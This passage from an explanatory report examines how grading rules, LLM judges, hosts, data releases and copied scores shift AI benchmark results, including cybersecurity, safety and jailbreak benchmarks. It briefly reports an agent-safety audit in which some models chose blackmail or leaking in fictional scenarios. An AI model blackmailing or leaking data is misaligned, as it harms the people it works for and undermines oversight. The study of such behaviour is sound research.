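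Re-scoring can produce gaps almost as large. RedSage-Bench's code computes three scores from the same answers, and its makers did not say which is official. Exact match gives credit only if the whole output is the right letter, while prefix match only requires the output to begin with it. The third rule searches the text for a letter that looks like an answer. The table shows seven of the ten models, with scores in percent.

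| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gives the right letter and then adds more text, so it gains 79.7 points when the grading rule changes from exact to prefix match. Foundation-Sec leads RedSage-Qwen3 by 68 points under exact match but trails it by seven under prefix match.

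The median difference between exact and prefix match is only 1.3 points because the scores of six of the ten models change by less than two points. The other four change by more than 24. If an auditor instead measures the gap between each model's best and worst scores across all three rules, the median rises to 13 points. Reporting only the median would hide the problem from anyone using one of the four sensitive models, though reporting only the maximum would exaggerate it.

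### Errors to repair and choices to defend

Qwen3.6 was cut off before it could answer, and a five-token output limit made every GPT-5.4 request fail. Both were errors, and CyberMetric's prompt contains another. It shows the required answer format with the letter X in place of the real choice, and four models mishandled this placeholder. Gemma-4 mostly copied the X, while Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. The models gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

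Errors like these don't count towards operationalisation sensitivity, but other settings have more than one reasonable value. The table shows the effects of four such settings in percentage points. Each median covers the models for which Berriche and colleagues summarised the effect.

| Choice | Options | Largest difference | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction on RedSage-Bench | Exact or prefix match | 79.7 | 1.3 |
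| Source of a multiple-choice answer | The model's written answer, or the option it gives the highest probability | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Prompt style on one AthenaBench task | No worked examples, some examples, or step-by-step reasoning | 40 | 7 |
| Unreadable answers on another AthenaBench task | Left out, or counted as the worst possible answer | 85.4 | 55.9 |

In the second choice, between scoring written answers and scoring probabilities, neither method always gives higher scores. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scores 45.7% from its written answers and 86.6% from its probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scores 85.9% from its written answers and 59.2% from its probabilities. Probabilities test whether the model favours the right option, while written answers also test whether it can state that option in a form the code can parse. Users normally see the written answer, which is a reason to prefer it when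 assessing how the model will perform in use.

Leaving unreadable answers out of the score is reasonable when there are few of them. But on one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000. Both were correct, so the released code, which leaves out the rest, reports 100.0%. Counting the rest as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither score is a good measure of how well Gemma-4 knows the subject. A minimum share of readable answers, like the 50% that Zhan and colleagues required on InjecAgent, would have removed the score from the comparison.

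### Two similar tasks, two rankings

The choice of benchmark can change which model looks better at a named skill. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test models on attributing an attack to the group behind it and on rating how severe a software vulnerability is. Berriche and colleagues compared the two benchmarks' rankings of ten models using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.24 for attribution and 0.29 for severity. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agree on about 28 of the 45 pairs for attribution and about 29 for severity.

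AthenaBench and CTI-Bench score attribution differently. AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong, while CTI-Bench has both a strict score and a lenient one that gives credit for naming a related group. With the same answers, Qwen3.6 gets 32% on the strict score and 62% on the lenient one. A related group might be useful to an analyst who wants a lead, but not to somebody about to accuse a government publicly. Scoring is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between the benchmarks, though, because the CTI-Bench task has only 50 questions. A model that would get half of all such questions right could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% by chance.

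The severity tasks are larger, with 1,000 and 2,000 questions. CTI-Bench reports the average error in the severity score, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the same kind of error into a percentage, 100 × (1 − error / 7.7), with a floor of zero, so higher is better and an average error of 1.54 becomes 80%. A reader who misses this difference will read one ranking backwards. The conversion doesn't otherwise change the order of the models, so any remaining difference in ranking must come from the questions or another part of the code.

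The extraction rules are a likely source of differing results. A model has to give its severity rating as a standard string of symbols. AthenaBench's code looks for the string on the last line of the answer, while CTI-Bench's code takes the last such string anywhere in the text. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same stored CTI-Bench answers. Where at least one rule found a rating, the two gave different results 30.4% of the time. The results never differed for GPT-5.4 but differed 96.5% of the time for Primus-Merged, which tends to add unrelated text after its rating.

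### Rankings under one set of rules

To see how much this affects model comparisons, Berriche and colleagues built a common harness, a program that runs every benchmark with the same settings wherever the task allows. The questions and correct answers stayed the same. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The exception, GPT-5.4, never moved more than one place.

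The Spearman correlation between the original and new rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 on six benchmarks, and was 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on the cybersecurity questions from MMLU. All four specialised cybersecurity models fell three to seven places on the MMLU questions. There are only 100 of these questions, but the shifts don't seem to result from the particular questions chosen. When Berriche and colleagues resampled each benchmark's questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

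This is strong evidence against choosing a cybersecurity model from the original scores. It is weaker evidence about sensitivity to defensible choices, because the harness both repairs errors and changes debatable settings. Both affect Gemma-4, which rises by three to seven places on every benchmark, partly because the original code treated so many of its answers as unreadable. Each place it gains pushes another model down, so a model can lose rank even if its own score doesn't fall. Berriche and colleagues present the harness as a diagnostic tool, not as the one correct way to run the tests. An auditor who wanted to isolate the effect of choices would first repair the errors and then vary only the settings still in dispute.

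### Scaffolds, temperature and the company that hosts the model

A model working as an agent also needs a scaffold, the program that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its commands. In a newsletter post on how evaluators run benchmarks, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both released in 2025.

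Two kinds of scaffold are defensible, depending on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Using the same simple scaffold for every model gives a fair comparison of the models. Using the best product built around each model shows what people can achieve with it, but the comparison then includes the work of each product's engineers. Developers may also tune a customised scaffold to the test.

Settings matter much less on a simple multiple-choice test. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss, another 2025 model, on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions, chance alone produces a 95% range of about six points either side of a true score of 77%, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when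 it repeated one setup.

The newer cybersecurity measurements, from spring 2026, show a similar pattern with one large exception. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its code uses the server's default, which in practice meant no randomness. Berriche and colleagues tested both settings on the same 500 questions. For eight of the ten models, the score changed by three points or less. Primus-Merged rose from 17.2% without randomness to 57.2% with it, mainly because it followed the answer format more often. Berriche and colleagues classify the change to 1.0 as a repair because the code contradicts the paper. But both temperatures are in common use, so an auditor could also treat the setting as a choice and report both scores.

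Many companies can host the same open model, and its score can depend on which host the evaluator uses. Epoch AI compared several hosts on GPQA-Diamond and found differences for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers for this comparison, and newly released models had more problems than established ones. One host did not receive the setting for how much a model should reason, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. An evaluator who notices such faults can rerun the test on another host, but otherwise the published score will include the host's failures.

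### The same judge on a second run

Fixed rules cannot mark essays or decide whether a long answer is harmful, so many evaluators use an LLM judge. This adds a second model, with its own prompt and settings, to the pipeline. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested how repeatable such a judge's verdicts are and how much they depend on its instructions.

The experiment used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a judge decides which of two models gave the better answer. Yorke kept the answers fixed, with GPT-4.1 mini as the candidate and o3-mini as its opponent. The judge, GPT-4.1, saw each pair twice, once in each order, and gave one of five verdicts, ranging from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Yorke scored these verdicts from −2 to +2 and averaged each pair's two scores. A positive average is a win for the candidate, a negative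 one is a loss and zero is a tie.

The judge's instructions varied in whether they used the benchmark's own criteria or put accuracy first, whether they asked for reasoning before the verdict or for the verdict alone, and whether they described the task as coding assistance. Combining these options gives eight setups. Yorke ran each one twice, and the default setup a third time, always at temperature zero. That setting is meant to remove randomness, but a model on a company's servers can still give different answers to the same request.

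On a scale from 0 to 100, the candidate scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in three runs of the default setup. Yet when Yorke compared one run with another, an average of 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome, a share called test-retest disagreement. The average score hardly moved because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 against it. If every change were the same size, 98 of them would cancel, leaving a net gain on only seven of about 500 prompts. But the sizes differ, and verdicts can also become stronger or weaker without changing the winner, so the average scores still vary by about a point.

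Test-retest disagreement also complicates the comparison of two sets of instructions. If 27% of outcomes differ between setups A and B, many of them might have differed anyway. Yorke therefore calculates an excess over test-retest disagreement. Let D(A, B) be the share of outcomes that differ between a run of A and a run of B, and let D(A, A) and D(B, B) be the shares that differ between two runs of the same setup. Then

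excess = D(A, B) − [D(A, A) + D(B, B)] / 2

The table compares the default with the three setups that change one option.

| Judge's instructions | Change in average score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Setup's own test-retest disagreement | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | | | 21.2% | |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
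| Verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |

For the setup without reasoning, the calculation is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2, or 28.2. Putting accuracy first barely affects the average, but it changes more outcomes than repetition alone would.

An excess can arise because one setup is more consistent than the other, even if they don't favour different answers. Suppose on one prompt A gives a win half the time and a tie half the time, while B always gives a tie. Their outcomes differ 50% of the time, A differs from itself 50% of the time and B never does, so the excess is 25 points. In general, if setup A gives outcome i with probability pᵢ and B gives it with probability qᵢ, the expected excess on that prompt is ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². It is zero only when each outcome has the same probability under both setups. A difference in consistency contributed to the excess when the judge gave no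 reasoning, because its verdicts were more repeatable and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

The changes were concentrated among close calls. A rerun changed the outcome on 43% of prompts where the judge had rated the two answers exactly equal, and on about 5% where its preference was strongest. Yorke chose two models with almost equal published scores, so close calls were common, and the 21.2% is probably higher than it would be for models that differ more. Another study that Yorke cites reran four judges ten times and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed.

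How much this matters depends on what the verdicts are used for. The default setup is steady enough to decide which of these two models is better overall. It may not be steady enough for a leaderboard, because the same three runs would have ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models. A developer who uses single verdicts to flag answers for a safety review could get a noticeably different list from one run to the next.

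### Judges in safety benchmarks

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. It marked each answer as harmful or not under 12 different prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they asked the judge to check each claim separately or give one overall assessment, and in whether they described the judge as a safety expert. Each of the four combinations had three versions that differed only in wording.

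The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts, a swing of 24.2 points. The swing averaged 13.4 points across the six models and was only 2.1 for GPT-4.1. Rewording mattered more than the planned differences between prompts, since the swing still averaged 10.8 points among versions meant to be equivalent. Zhang did not repeat any setup, so some of this could be variation between runs. But rerunning Yorke's judge moved its average by only about a point, so chance is unlikely to explain a swing of 24 points.

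Most of the swing seems to come from copyright requests, where the harmful share moved by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could move the total by about ten points by itself. Judges can reasonably differ over whether a close paraphrase of a song breaks the rules. An auditor interested in weapons or cybercrime could report those categories separately and get much more stable results.

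The ranking of the six models varied less than their scores. The τ between the rankings from two prompts averaged 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 stayed the least safe and MiniMax M2 the safest in nearly all comparisons. The middle of the ranking was less stable. When Zhang resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places under at least two of the prompts in 84% of the samples. A new prompt would therefore usually not change which models rank among the worst, but it might change which of two neighbouring mid-table models ranks as safer. It could also change whether a model meets a limit of 20% harmful answers, since DeepSeek V3 is above that limit under some prompts and below it under others.

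Zhang also tried three judge models. GLM-5 classified 14.2% of answers as harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. The difference can't be attributed to the judge alone, because GLM-5 received only the third wording of each prompt, and that wording generally raised the rate when Claude was the judge too.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) separates the effect of the judge from that of the prompt more cleanly, though for text quality in 27 languages rather than for safety. The study combined four open-weight judges with nine prompting strategies and collected more than a million scores. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy 1.2%, and their interaction 5.6%. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a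 five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. A prompt that works well with one judge therefore may not work well with another, and averaging over judges would hide these opposite effects.

### Comparing attack success rates

Safety researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing these rates across studies often gives no sound basis for concluding that one model is safer than another. They treat each rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity. In their account, a comparison is meaningful if the underlying quantities are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity.

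They explain the first condition with a medical trial. No one would compare survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one, however many patients took part. Success rates are also not comparable if one study makes a single attempt at each request and another makes several, counting the request as a success if any attempt works. If every attempt is independent and has a 10% chance of success, the success rate is 10% with one attempt per request and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten.

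There is also no general formula for converting between single-attempt and multiple-attempt success rates. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate is 10% with either one attempt or ten. To convert the rates, an auditor needs to know how the chance of success varies between requests, which a published average doesn't include. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature spread these chances out considerably, even at settings where the average single-attempt rate stayed almost the same.

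Two studies can also differ in which requests they include and what they count as misbehaviour. A model may look worse only because its study used harder requests or a stricter definition.

The second condition concerns the judge, whose errors may affect some models more than others. In an invented example, two models each misbehave in 10% of cases, and the judge catches 90% of those. It also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless answers and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in a more dramatic style. The measured rates are 0.09 + 0.018, or about 11%, and 0.09 + 0.135, or about 23%. The second model appears to misbehave about twice as often, and a larger sample would make this false difference look more certain. In practice, results can differ greatly between grading procedures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports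 average success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8% from three procedures in the same experiment.

Comparisons within one study are usually safer, since the researchers can use the same requests, number of attempts, settings and judge for every model. They still need to check whether the judge makes more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'. If two studies have published their raw answers, an auditor can re-score both sets with one judge. That deals with differences in grading but not in the requests or number of attempts.

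### When different judges agree

Changing the judge does not always change the result. When Wang and colleagues had a second judge grade their fictional blackmail and leaking scenarios, the two sets of model scores had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation for jailbreak resistance was 0.98, so the choice between these judges could hardly have affected the audit's conclusions about either outcome. AgentHarm safety and refusals had a lower correlation of 0.69, but those two scores treat failed attempts differently, so this figure does not compare judges.

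The judges agreed so closely partly because the models behaved very differently. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. When models are that far apart, two judges can disagree about a fair number of answers and still produce almost the same ranking. Yorke's two models were nearly equal, so small disagreements could change which one ranked higher. A high correlation also doesn't show that the judges gave similar scores, which matters if models have to meet a fixed safety threshold.

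Judges agree most easily when they can check responses against a correct answer. The common harness for cybersecurity benchmarks uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, which is also one of the models being graded. To check for favouritism, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 437,508 of the same answers. The two judges gave the same verdict on 99.6%, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded its own answers. In these tests, the judge mostly has to find a letter or code in the text and compare it with the key. Deciding whether an answer is harmful enough to count takes far more judgement, so the 99.6% is a poor guide to how often safety judges will agree.

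Judges that agree may also share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish that they are accurate. Neither Zhang nor Yorke had a substantial set of human verdicts to compare with, so their experiments show how far judges' verdicts move but not which instructions give the right ones. Berriche and colleagues did check their judge against people, using 120 gradings picked from the cases most likely to cause trouble. Two people labelled each one independently and then settled their differences. The judge was right on 113.

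## Does it matter who produced the scores and which release of the data was used?

An auditor can compare 20 models without testing any of them by copying published scores. Developers publish some when they release a model, and independent groups publish others. The benchmark questions usually come from someone else too. A problem with the origin of either the scores or the questions can change the audit's conclusion even if the grading is perfect.

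Scores can be first-party, from the developer of the tested model, or third-party, from an outside group such as Epoch AI. An auditor can also run the tests directly. Developers know which settings suit their models but have a commercial reason to choose flattering ones. Outside groups have less reason to favour anyone, but they may miss a setting that a model needs. Running the tests directly gives the auditor the most control and costs the most.

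### One check, two sets of scores

In their agent-safety audit, Wang and colleagues first used the MMLU and GPQA scores that developers had published with their models, then replaced these with scores they measured themselves. Every model answered the same 500 MMLU questions without worked examples and the same 198 GPQA questions with step-by-step reasoning.

The change raised MMLU's loading on the first principal component from 0.42 to 0.74, past the planned minimum of 0.6. Loadings on this scale are correlations, so squaring them shows that the share of variance in MMLU scores captured by the component rose from 18% to 55%. The check matters because every capability-adjusted result in the audit depends on this measure.

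The developers' scores probably fit together less well because each developer tests in its own way. One might give the model five worked examples and another none, which adds differences unrelated to capability. But such noise in the MMLU scores is unlikely to explain all of the drop in MMLU's correlation with the component from 0.74 to 0.42. If the component had stayed the same, a drop that large would require random differences about one and a half times as large as the real differences between models. MMLU scores in the audit's expanded panel have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so the noise would need a standard deviation of around 13 points. The GPQA scores changed too, which altered the component, and with only 18 models a few large changes can shift a loading substantially.

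Changing the data after a failed check deserves some suspicion, because an auditor could keep changing it until the check passed, and because Wang and colleagues' planning notes have no independent timestamps. The uniform rerun is still the better choice, and an auditor could have justified it before seeing either loading.

Scores that auditors produce themselves can also have gaps in their documentation. For the expanded panel, Wang and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models. They did not fix the route or the model version, so anyone who repeats the work later may test slightly different models under the same names. The run dates in their data files are hard-coded, so they are not evidence of when the tests took place.

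### How copying can separate equal models

Developers' reports often compare a new model with older ones, and many of the older models' scores are copied from other reports. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, chosen at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a popular software library. Of the 40, 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and eight reran every model under one setup. Only eight included any third-party evaluation.

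Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that every quotation they relied on was real, but no person has checked the coding. The two coders agreed fairly well on these questions, scoring 0.73 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reports date from 2020 to 2026, and practice may be improving. Of the ten reports from 2025, four reran every model and five copied scores, but with so few reports, the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

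Copying published scores can create a gap between equal models. Suppose models A and B would both score 76% under a common setup. A's developer uses a setup that raises A's score by four points, perhaps because the prompt suits A, and B's developer uses one that lowers B's score by two. A table of the published scores then shows A ahead by 80% to 74%.

The published gap between two models equals the real gap plus the difference between the effects of their setups. If every setup raises scores by ten points, copying scores does not change the ranking. The order of two models reverses only when the effects of their setups differ by more than the models' abilities do. A copied score is therefore good enough to show that a current model beats one from three years ago, but it is poor evidence of which of two close rivals is better.

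A reader who knows the prompts, tools and sampling settings behind a score can at least guess whether it is too high or too low. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses coding scores that developers published for several models released in the same week of September 2026. Taken at face value, the scores would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for agentic coding, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that conclusion because the developers say very little about these settings.

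If a developer reruns every model under one setup, the protocols are no longer mixed, but the developer still chooses the setup. A setup tuned on the new model could put all its rivals at a disadvantage. An auditor should therefore record who ran a test as well as whether every model was tested in the same way.

### Two reruns of the same benchmarks

Two studies can rank models differently even when each treats all its models alike. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project, on 14 shared benchmarks. The two sets of rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, which they excluded.

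The contrast is less informative than it looks because the two studies share only three models. With three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in six. Desai and colleagues also chose the four benchmarks because their model rankings differed from HELM's, so a low average ρ was certain. The models' answers are better evidence for excluding these benchmarks. On the Dyck benchmark, for example, Llama-2-70B produced nothing that the scorer could read.

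Desai and colleagues applied the exclusion rule only to the eight benchmarks with free-text answers. The four they kept rank the three models in HELM's order, apart from one tie, so their correlations are 1 or close to it. The ten benchmarks left in the analysis have an average correlation of 0.74, so the six multiple-choice ones must average only about 0.6. Some of those six must therefore also have ranked the models differently from HELM, but they were not excluded.

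The scores themselves can be much further apart than the rankings. On EntityMatching, a multiple-choice test, Llama-2-7B scored 85% in HELM and 18% in the newer study. The procedures differed in at least three ways:

- HELM showed each model a few worked examples, whereas Desai and colleagues showed none.
- HELM used a temperature of 0, whereas Desai and colleagues used 1.
- HELM tested the base versions of the Llama models, whereas Desai and colleagues tested the chat versions.

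Because of the last difference, the two studies did not test quite the same models, even though a table might list both as "Llama-2-7B". The worked examples probably matter most on the free-text benchmarks, because they show a model what format its answer should take. Without them, the score also depends on whether the model follows written instructions about format. That may be fair to test if users will rely on such instructions, but a bracket-matching test like Dyck isn't meant to measure it.

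### Which differences between releases matter?

The R-Judge paper describes 569 records, but the release that Wang and colleagues downloaded has 571. Removing the two extra records would change the F1 of always answering "unsafe" from 0.690 to 0.689 if both are unsafe, or to 0.692 if both are safe. The five models that this constant answer beats all score far lower, so the two records cannot affect that finding.

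Berriche and colleagues found far larger gaps when they compared the number of questions reported in each cybersecurity benchmark's documentation with the number in the public release and the number they could use.

| Benchmark | Reported | Released | Used in the audit | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval | 2,126 | 2,189 | 2,189 | The stated total doesn't match the counts by topic |
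| CTI-Bench | 4,947 | 5,610 | 4,610 | A counting problem, and one set outside the audit's scope |
| SECURE | 4,068 | 4,068 | 2,502 | The audit covers three of six tasks |
| CyberMetric | 10,000 | 10,180 | 500 | The audit uses only a set that people had checked |
| SecBench | 47,910 | 3,000 | 661 | Most questions are not public, and few of the rest are in English |

The SecEval discrepancy is harmless because the released file matches the counts by topic and the audit used the whole file. Part of the CTI-Bench discrepancy is also harmless. For one task, the CTI-Bench paper gives the number of attack techniques the task draws on (397) instead of the number of questions (60). Replacing 397 with 60 reduces the reported total to 4,610, which is the number in the audit.

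The auditors' choice of data for SECURE and CyberMetric could affect their results. The 500 checked questions in CyberMetric should contain fewer errors than the full 10,000, but they may be easier or cover different topics. A score on one set is not directly comparable with a score on the other, even though people may call both "CyberMetric".

SecBench is the most serious case. Its 661 usable questions are 1.4% of the reported total, and they are not a random sample of it. All of them are English multiple-choice questions, and outsiders cannot tell how the 44,910 unreleased questions differ from the released ones. The small number matters less, because a model that would get 70% of all questions like these right would still score within about 3.5 points of that on 95% of 661-question tests. An auditor can use the 661 to compare models on English multiple-choice questions about security,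 but not to check a score from the whole benchmark.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Auditors who use the same release still inherit any mistakes in it. Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 10% of questions, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly then scores 0.9 × 90%, or 81%, and one that answers 80% correctly scores 72%. The errors lower both scores and shrink the gap from ten points to nine, but they don't change the order. They do affect an audit of whether any model reaches 90%, because even a model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%.

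Researchers now use AI agents to look for such faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auto Benchmark Audit. (A different team did the agent-safety audit.) One agent collects a task's instructions, reference answer, tests and software environment. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects these files and reports faults in the instructions, environment or evaluation, citing the file where it found each one. A fault is major if it makes the task unsolvable, and minor if an expert could work around it.

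Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran the system on tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine domains. The table shows five of the domains and the total.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
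| All nine domains | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% |

In mathematics, most faults are in the instructions, such as ambiguous questions. In safety, about half are in the evaluation, including unreliable LLM judges and marking criteria that leave out acceptable answers. If the 42.2% figure is roughly right, faulty tasks could explain some of the low agreement between safety benchmarks that share a label.

The percentages are estimates, because the auditing agent also makes mistakes. When people reviewed 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If 73% held everywhere, about 19% of all tasks would have a confirmed major fault. The system also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for command-line agents, had independently fixed. The 56 reviewed faults came from 12 benchmarks that developers often cite for frontier models,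 so the confirmation rate may differ for safety benchmarks. An auditing agent may report a fault in a safety task that calls for a judgement by design.

Berriche and colleagues used a different method to look for wrong answers in the key. They flagged questions on which most of their ten models disagreed with the key, then had an automated checker with search access examine 998 of them. The checker confirmed an error in 238 cases, or 23.8%, and found the key correct in 653, so the key was usually right even when most models disagreed with it. The 23.8% is the error rate among these flagged questions, not across the benchmarks.

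The 238 confirmed errors are about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions in that audit. This is far below 25.7%, partly because the two teams count different things. Berriche and colleagues looked only for wrong answers, and their method cannot find an error when most models give the same wrong answer as the key. Auto Benchmark Audit also counts missing software, ambiguous wording and unfair tests.

### SWE-bench Verified and answers that models have seen

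In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in its internal evaluations. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report that OpenAI cited two of the problems as examples of unreliable grading when it explained the decision. Without searching the web, Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged both as having major faults. It can also read transcripts of agents attempting the tasks. People reviewed 25 of the major faults it found this way in SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 23.

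Tests that reject valid solutions lower scores, while tests that check too little raise them by accepting bad solutions. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues cite an earlier study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's problems. The two kinds of error can partly cancel in a model's average score, but not necessarily to the same extent for every model.

Training exposure is a separate concern. The accepted fixes for the problems in SWE-bench Verified are online, so a model trained on public code may have seen both the problem and its solution. If so, a correct answer may show that the model remembers the fix, and is weaker evidence that it could repair unfamiliar software. Newer models have had more chances to see old problems, so exposure can also exaggerate progress over time.

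Exposure to the answers raises scores most on faulty tasks. If a test rejects every correct solution except the original one, a model that works out a different solution will fail and a model that reproduces the original will pass. In the earlier example with a 10% error rate, suppose model A can correctly answer 90% of the questions and has never seen the key. Model B can correctly answer only 85% but has memorised the official answers to all the faulty questions. A scores 81%, while B scores 0.9 × 85% + 10%, or 86.5%. B leads by 5.5 points although it is the less capable model. Auditors can also treat it as a warning sign when a model solves a task nobody could solve from the instructions alone, because the model has probably seen the answer.

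An auditor can test for exposure by changing the questions. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which altered versions of SWE-bench tasks revealed overfitting that had inflated scores. Auditors usually can't check the training data directly. In Türkoğlu's sample, only two of the 40 reports describe the training data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. The coders often disagreed on that item, so the exact count is uncertain, but it is clearly low.

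### Do rankings survive when scores do not?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway.

One possible reason is that researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out which of two methods is better, which requires accurate rankings but not accurate scores. The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for it, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed.

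Several of the cases above fit this view. Two extra records in R-Judge don't change which models the constant answer beats, and random errors in an answer key shrink the gaps between models without reversing them. Removing the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues say that rankings also shifted, and they give an example. The higher averages alone don't show this, since every model's score could rise without changing the rankings.

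Model rankings are much less stable when the scores come from different sources. Copied scores can put one of two equal models well ahead of the other. Desai and colleagues ordered the same few models differently from HELM on at least four benchmarks. Applying common settings to eight cybersecurity benchmarks moved nine of ten models by three or more places on at least one benchmark. The ImageNet experiment could not have revealed such effects, because Recht and colleagues ran every model themselves and changed only the images. Their result is good evidence that a ranking can hold on new questions of the same kind, but not that it can hold across a mixture of prompts, graders and model versions.

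Exposure is harder to classify. If every model was exposed to the test to about the same extent, the ranking may hold. But developers train on different data at different times, and they rarely publish enough about that data for an auditor to check exposure. A ranking that compares a 2024 model with a 2026 model on questions from 2023 therefore needs to be confirmed on newer questions.

Even a stable ranking doesn't show whether any model meets a fixed safety threshold. Rankings are more stable when the models' scores are far apart, as many of the ImageNet models' were after several years of rapid progress. When rival developers release models in the same week, the real gap may be a point or two, and a small difference in how each developer ran the test can reverse the order.

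## How much depends on which models were compared?

Even an auditor who runs every test directly, with the same settings and data release, has to decide which models to include. Early in their agent-safety audit, Wang and colleagues compared seven models on R-Judge and AgentHarm. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64. They read this as a trade-off, because models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed to complete more of the harmful tasks. When they expanded the panel to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

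### How often seven models mislead

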